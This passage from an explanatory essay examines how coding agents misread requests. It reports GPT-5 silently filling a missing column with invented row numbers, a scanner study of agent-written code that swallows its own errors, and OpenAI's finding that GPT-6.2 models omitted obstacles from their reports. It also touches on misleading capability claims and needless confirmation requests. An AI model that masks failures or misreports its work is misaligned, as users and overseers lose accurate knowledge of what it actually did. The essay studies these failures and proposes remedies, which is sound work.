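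GPT-4 explained in three of its ten replies that the column was probably missing, although Twiss had asked for code only. In six others, it wrote code that would report an error if the column wasn't there, and in one it repeated the original program. In nine of ten replies, GPT-4.1 wrote code that listed the columns the table did have, with a comment suggesting that Twiss check them. GPT-5 made the error disappear all ten times by adding 1 to each row's number. In a table with 500 rows, the new column would normally contain the numbers from 1 to 500, whatever the real values should have been. Twiss found a similar trend from older to newer Claude models.

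The GPT-5 result is solid for this one prompt. A model that gave such a reply less than 74% of the time would do so ten times in a row less than once in 20 tries. But more trials of the same prompt can't show how the models handle other tasks, and Twiss designed this one to be impossible. The ban on commentary also removed the easiest way to report the problem. A coding agent with access to the data file could have checked the columns. All the GPT models in the test are also now more than a year old. Twiss suspects that developers trained newer models on whether users accepted their code, which would fit the selection argument, but the test can't show what caused the change.

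GPT-5's mistake is also hard to classify. The model may have taken the request to fix the error too literally, since the error did go away. Or it may have misread the request by guessing that "index_value" meant the row number, which is reasonable given the name. The replies that exposed the problem weren't consistently more literal either, since three of GPT-4's most helpful ones broke the instruction to return only code. So an agent that takes requests more literally won't necessarily make mistakes that are easier to see.

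### Code that hides its own failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, looked for quiet failures in a much larger sample. A typical example is a function that returns "ok" even if it fails to save some data, so the rest of the program carries on as if the data were safe. Parris built a scanner that uses fixed rules to find such patterns, and ran it on 955 files that coding agents had written or changed and 955 files attributed to people. The two groups matched in programming language and file size, with at most four human files from any one project.

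The scanner found 1.8 times as many high-severity problems in the agents' files:

| High-severity findings per file | AI-attributed | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.68 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Python | 0.29 | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| TypeScript | 0.32 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| All files | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.8 |

The gap was largest in exception handling, the part of a program that decides what to do when an operation fails. The AI-attributed files failed that check 263 times and the human ones 185 times. On several other checks the groups were about equal, and the human files did worse on the check for unsupervised background tasks. These mixed results make it less likely that the scanner is biased against the way AI models write code.

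Still, some findings may not be defects. A weather app that shows the last forecast it received when the server is down may be doing what its designers wanted. The severity ratings come from Parris's own rules, and the groups' programs may have had different purposes, which affects how they should handle errors. The figures for single languages also seem unstable. In an earlier pilot with 100 files per language in each group, Python showed almost no difference between the groups, and one file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human-written TypeScript files.

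Parris suggests that training on human feedback causes the pattern, because raters mark down a crash more heavily than a wrong or incomplete result. Parris doesn't test this and leaves a comparison of models before and after such training to future work. A simpler explanation is that models learned the pattern from tutorials and other public code that catches every error and keeps running.

An agent can also leave a failure out of its report to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A missing file is normally among the easiest failures to notice, but if the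 agent works around it without saying so, the user sees a finished report and has no reason to look for a gap.

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can often recognize an obstacle and report it if someone tells them to. Newer models are also not always worse in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the rate of misleading claims a model made about its own capabilities fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

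### When fewer errors cost more

Even if literal failures are easier to catch, a literal agent may be the worse choice, because it may fail much more often. In a comparison with invented figures, one agent follows instructions literally, while the other infers what the requester probably meant. A caught error does 1 unit of harm, such as the time needed to redo the task, and a missed error does 20.

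| | Literal agent | Inferring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 30% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 50% |
| Caught errors per 100 tasks | 28.5 | 5 |
| Missed errors per 100 tasks | 1.5 | 5 |
| Expected cost per task | 0.585 | 1.05 |

The expected cost per task is:

error rate × (share caught × 1 + share missed × cost of a missed error)

For the literal agent, this is 0.30 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.585. For the inferring agent, it is 0.10 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 20) = 1.05. The inferring agent makes a third as many errors, but its total is almost twice as high because it makes more than three times as many errors that nobody catches.

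If a missed error costs M instead of 20, the two agents cost the same when:

0.285 + 0.015M = 0.05 + 0.05M

This gives M ≈ 6.7. The inferring agent does less harm overall if a missed error is less than about 6.7 times as harmful as a caught one. That may well be true of a draft email but probably not of a payroll run.

Of these inputs, only the 50% catch rate is close to anything researchers have measured. In the experiments by Shen and Dissanayake and their colleagues, reviewers missed roughly half of the wrong programs that had passed a basic check, but most of those were errors in carrying out a task rather than misreadings of it. The 95% catch rate for literal failures and both error rates are guesses. How much harm a missed error does depends on the job, so nobody could give a general figure for it.

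The result is sensitive to the guesses. If a missed error is weighted at 20, the literal agent loses its advantage when reviewers catch less than about 87% of its errors, or more than about 74% of the inferring agent's. Silent failures like the delivery average or the invented column could easily push the literal agent's catch rate below 87%. Making misreadings easier to see might therefore be more useful than making agents more literal.

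### Four ways to expose a misreading

The easiest way to make these mistakes visible is for the agent to state its assumptions. If the report on delivery times includes the sentence "I counted orders still in transit as 0 days", the shop owner can see the mistake without opening the data. For a misread request, the agent has to spell out the meaning it chose instead of repeating the requester's ambiguous word. People skim long lists of assumptions, so the agent should mention only the few that would change the result.

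An agent can also stop with an error when it lacks something it needs, which would have been the right response to the missing column. Stopping leaves the task unfinished, but it replaces a plausible error with a visible one. This suits jobs where a wrong result could do a lot of damage before anyone looks at it. However, an agent that stopped whenever a word had two possible meanings would be a nuisance.

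In such cases, the agent can ask first. A question takes some of the requester's time and may delay the work, but it can prevent the error.

All these methods depend on the agent noticing that it is making a choice. An agent that hasn't considered a second meaning of "inactive" won't state its assumption, stop or ask.

Acceptance tests, which are examples of what a correct result would look like, avoid this problem if the requester writes them, ideally before seeing the output. The shop owner might write that if one order took 2 days, another took 4 and a third is still in transit, the average should be 3. The literal agent's method gives 2 and fails the test. An inferring agent that had misunderstood the purpose might fail it too. But the requester has to think of an example that separates the possible meanings, which is hard if they don't realize their request has more than one.

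An agent can help by proposing the examples. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier tools that generate test cases for a user to approve before the tools write any code. The paper describes this approach as effective but warns that it can burden users. Approving a proposed test is a form of review, so anchoring could affect it too.

### How often agents ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied coding agents that could ask for missing information. They had GPT-4o shorten each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details such as error messages and code samples. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full description and could answer an agent's questions using only that description and, if asked, the location of the files to change. If it didn't have the answer, it said so.

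In one part of the experiment, the researchers gave six models either the full or the shortened description and recorded whether they asked questions. A neutral prompt said the model could ask if something was unclear, and a stronger one said that asking questions was critical to success.

| | No question about a shortened task, neutral prompt | Question about a full task, neutral prompt | No question about a shortened task, strong prompt | Question about a full task, strong prompt |
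|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

With the neutral prompt, most of the models usually went ahead without asking, which fits Karpathy's complaint about coding agents. Encouraging the models to ask had very different effects. Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to and less often when it didn't. Llama asked about almost everything, DeepSeek-v2 asked less than before, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

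These figures may undercount how often agents noticed a gap, because the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that saw the gap but searched the code for the answer first could count as having missed it. But the gaps were also unusually easy to see. A bug report without an error message looks incomplete, while "without inactive customers" looks like a complete instruction. I expect agents to do worse on ambiguous wording than these results suggest.

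In another part of the experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions about the shortened tasks. This raised the number of problems they solved by up to 74% compared with not asking. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full description, while DeepSeek-v2 managed 59% and Llama 54%. Some of the shortfall came from poor questions. Llama's were often too general, and DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user might not know. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer and then searched for the files anyway.

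Asking questions didn't add many steps to the agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per task and averaged 75 steps instead of 65. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six and took no more steps than before. The burden on a person is harder to judge, because the simulated user answered at once and never got annoyed. Claude Sonnet 4 limited that burden by exploring the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find there.

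In the earlier cost example, suppose one task in five is unclear and the inferring agent guesses wrong on half of those, which produces its 10% error rate. If it asked as selectively as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the strong prompt, it would ask a question on about 19% of all tasks. If every answer resolved the ambiguity, its error rate would drop to 1.8% and the expected cost of errors would fall from 1.05 to 0.19. Asking would be worthwhile if an interruption cost less than about 4.6 times as much as a caught error. Most questions cost far less than redoing a task, so even an agent that noticed far fewer unclear requests could lower its total cost by asking.

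*Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) gave vague instructions to agents that operate phone apps and provided a simulated user to answer their questions. The existing systems used for comparison all tended to act on their own assumptions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train models to ask about the kinds that matter most.

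Developers also have to discourage pointless questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviors, it included unnecessary requests for confirmation among them. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. This is a reasonable way to limit the disruption from asking, but it depends on the model recognizing which of its assumptions are consequential.
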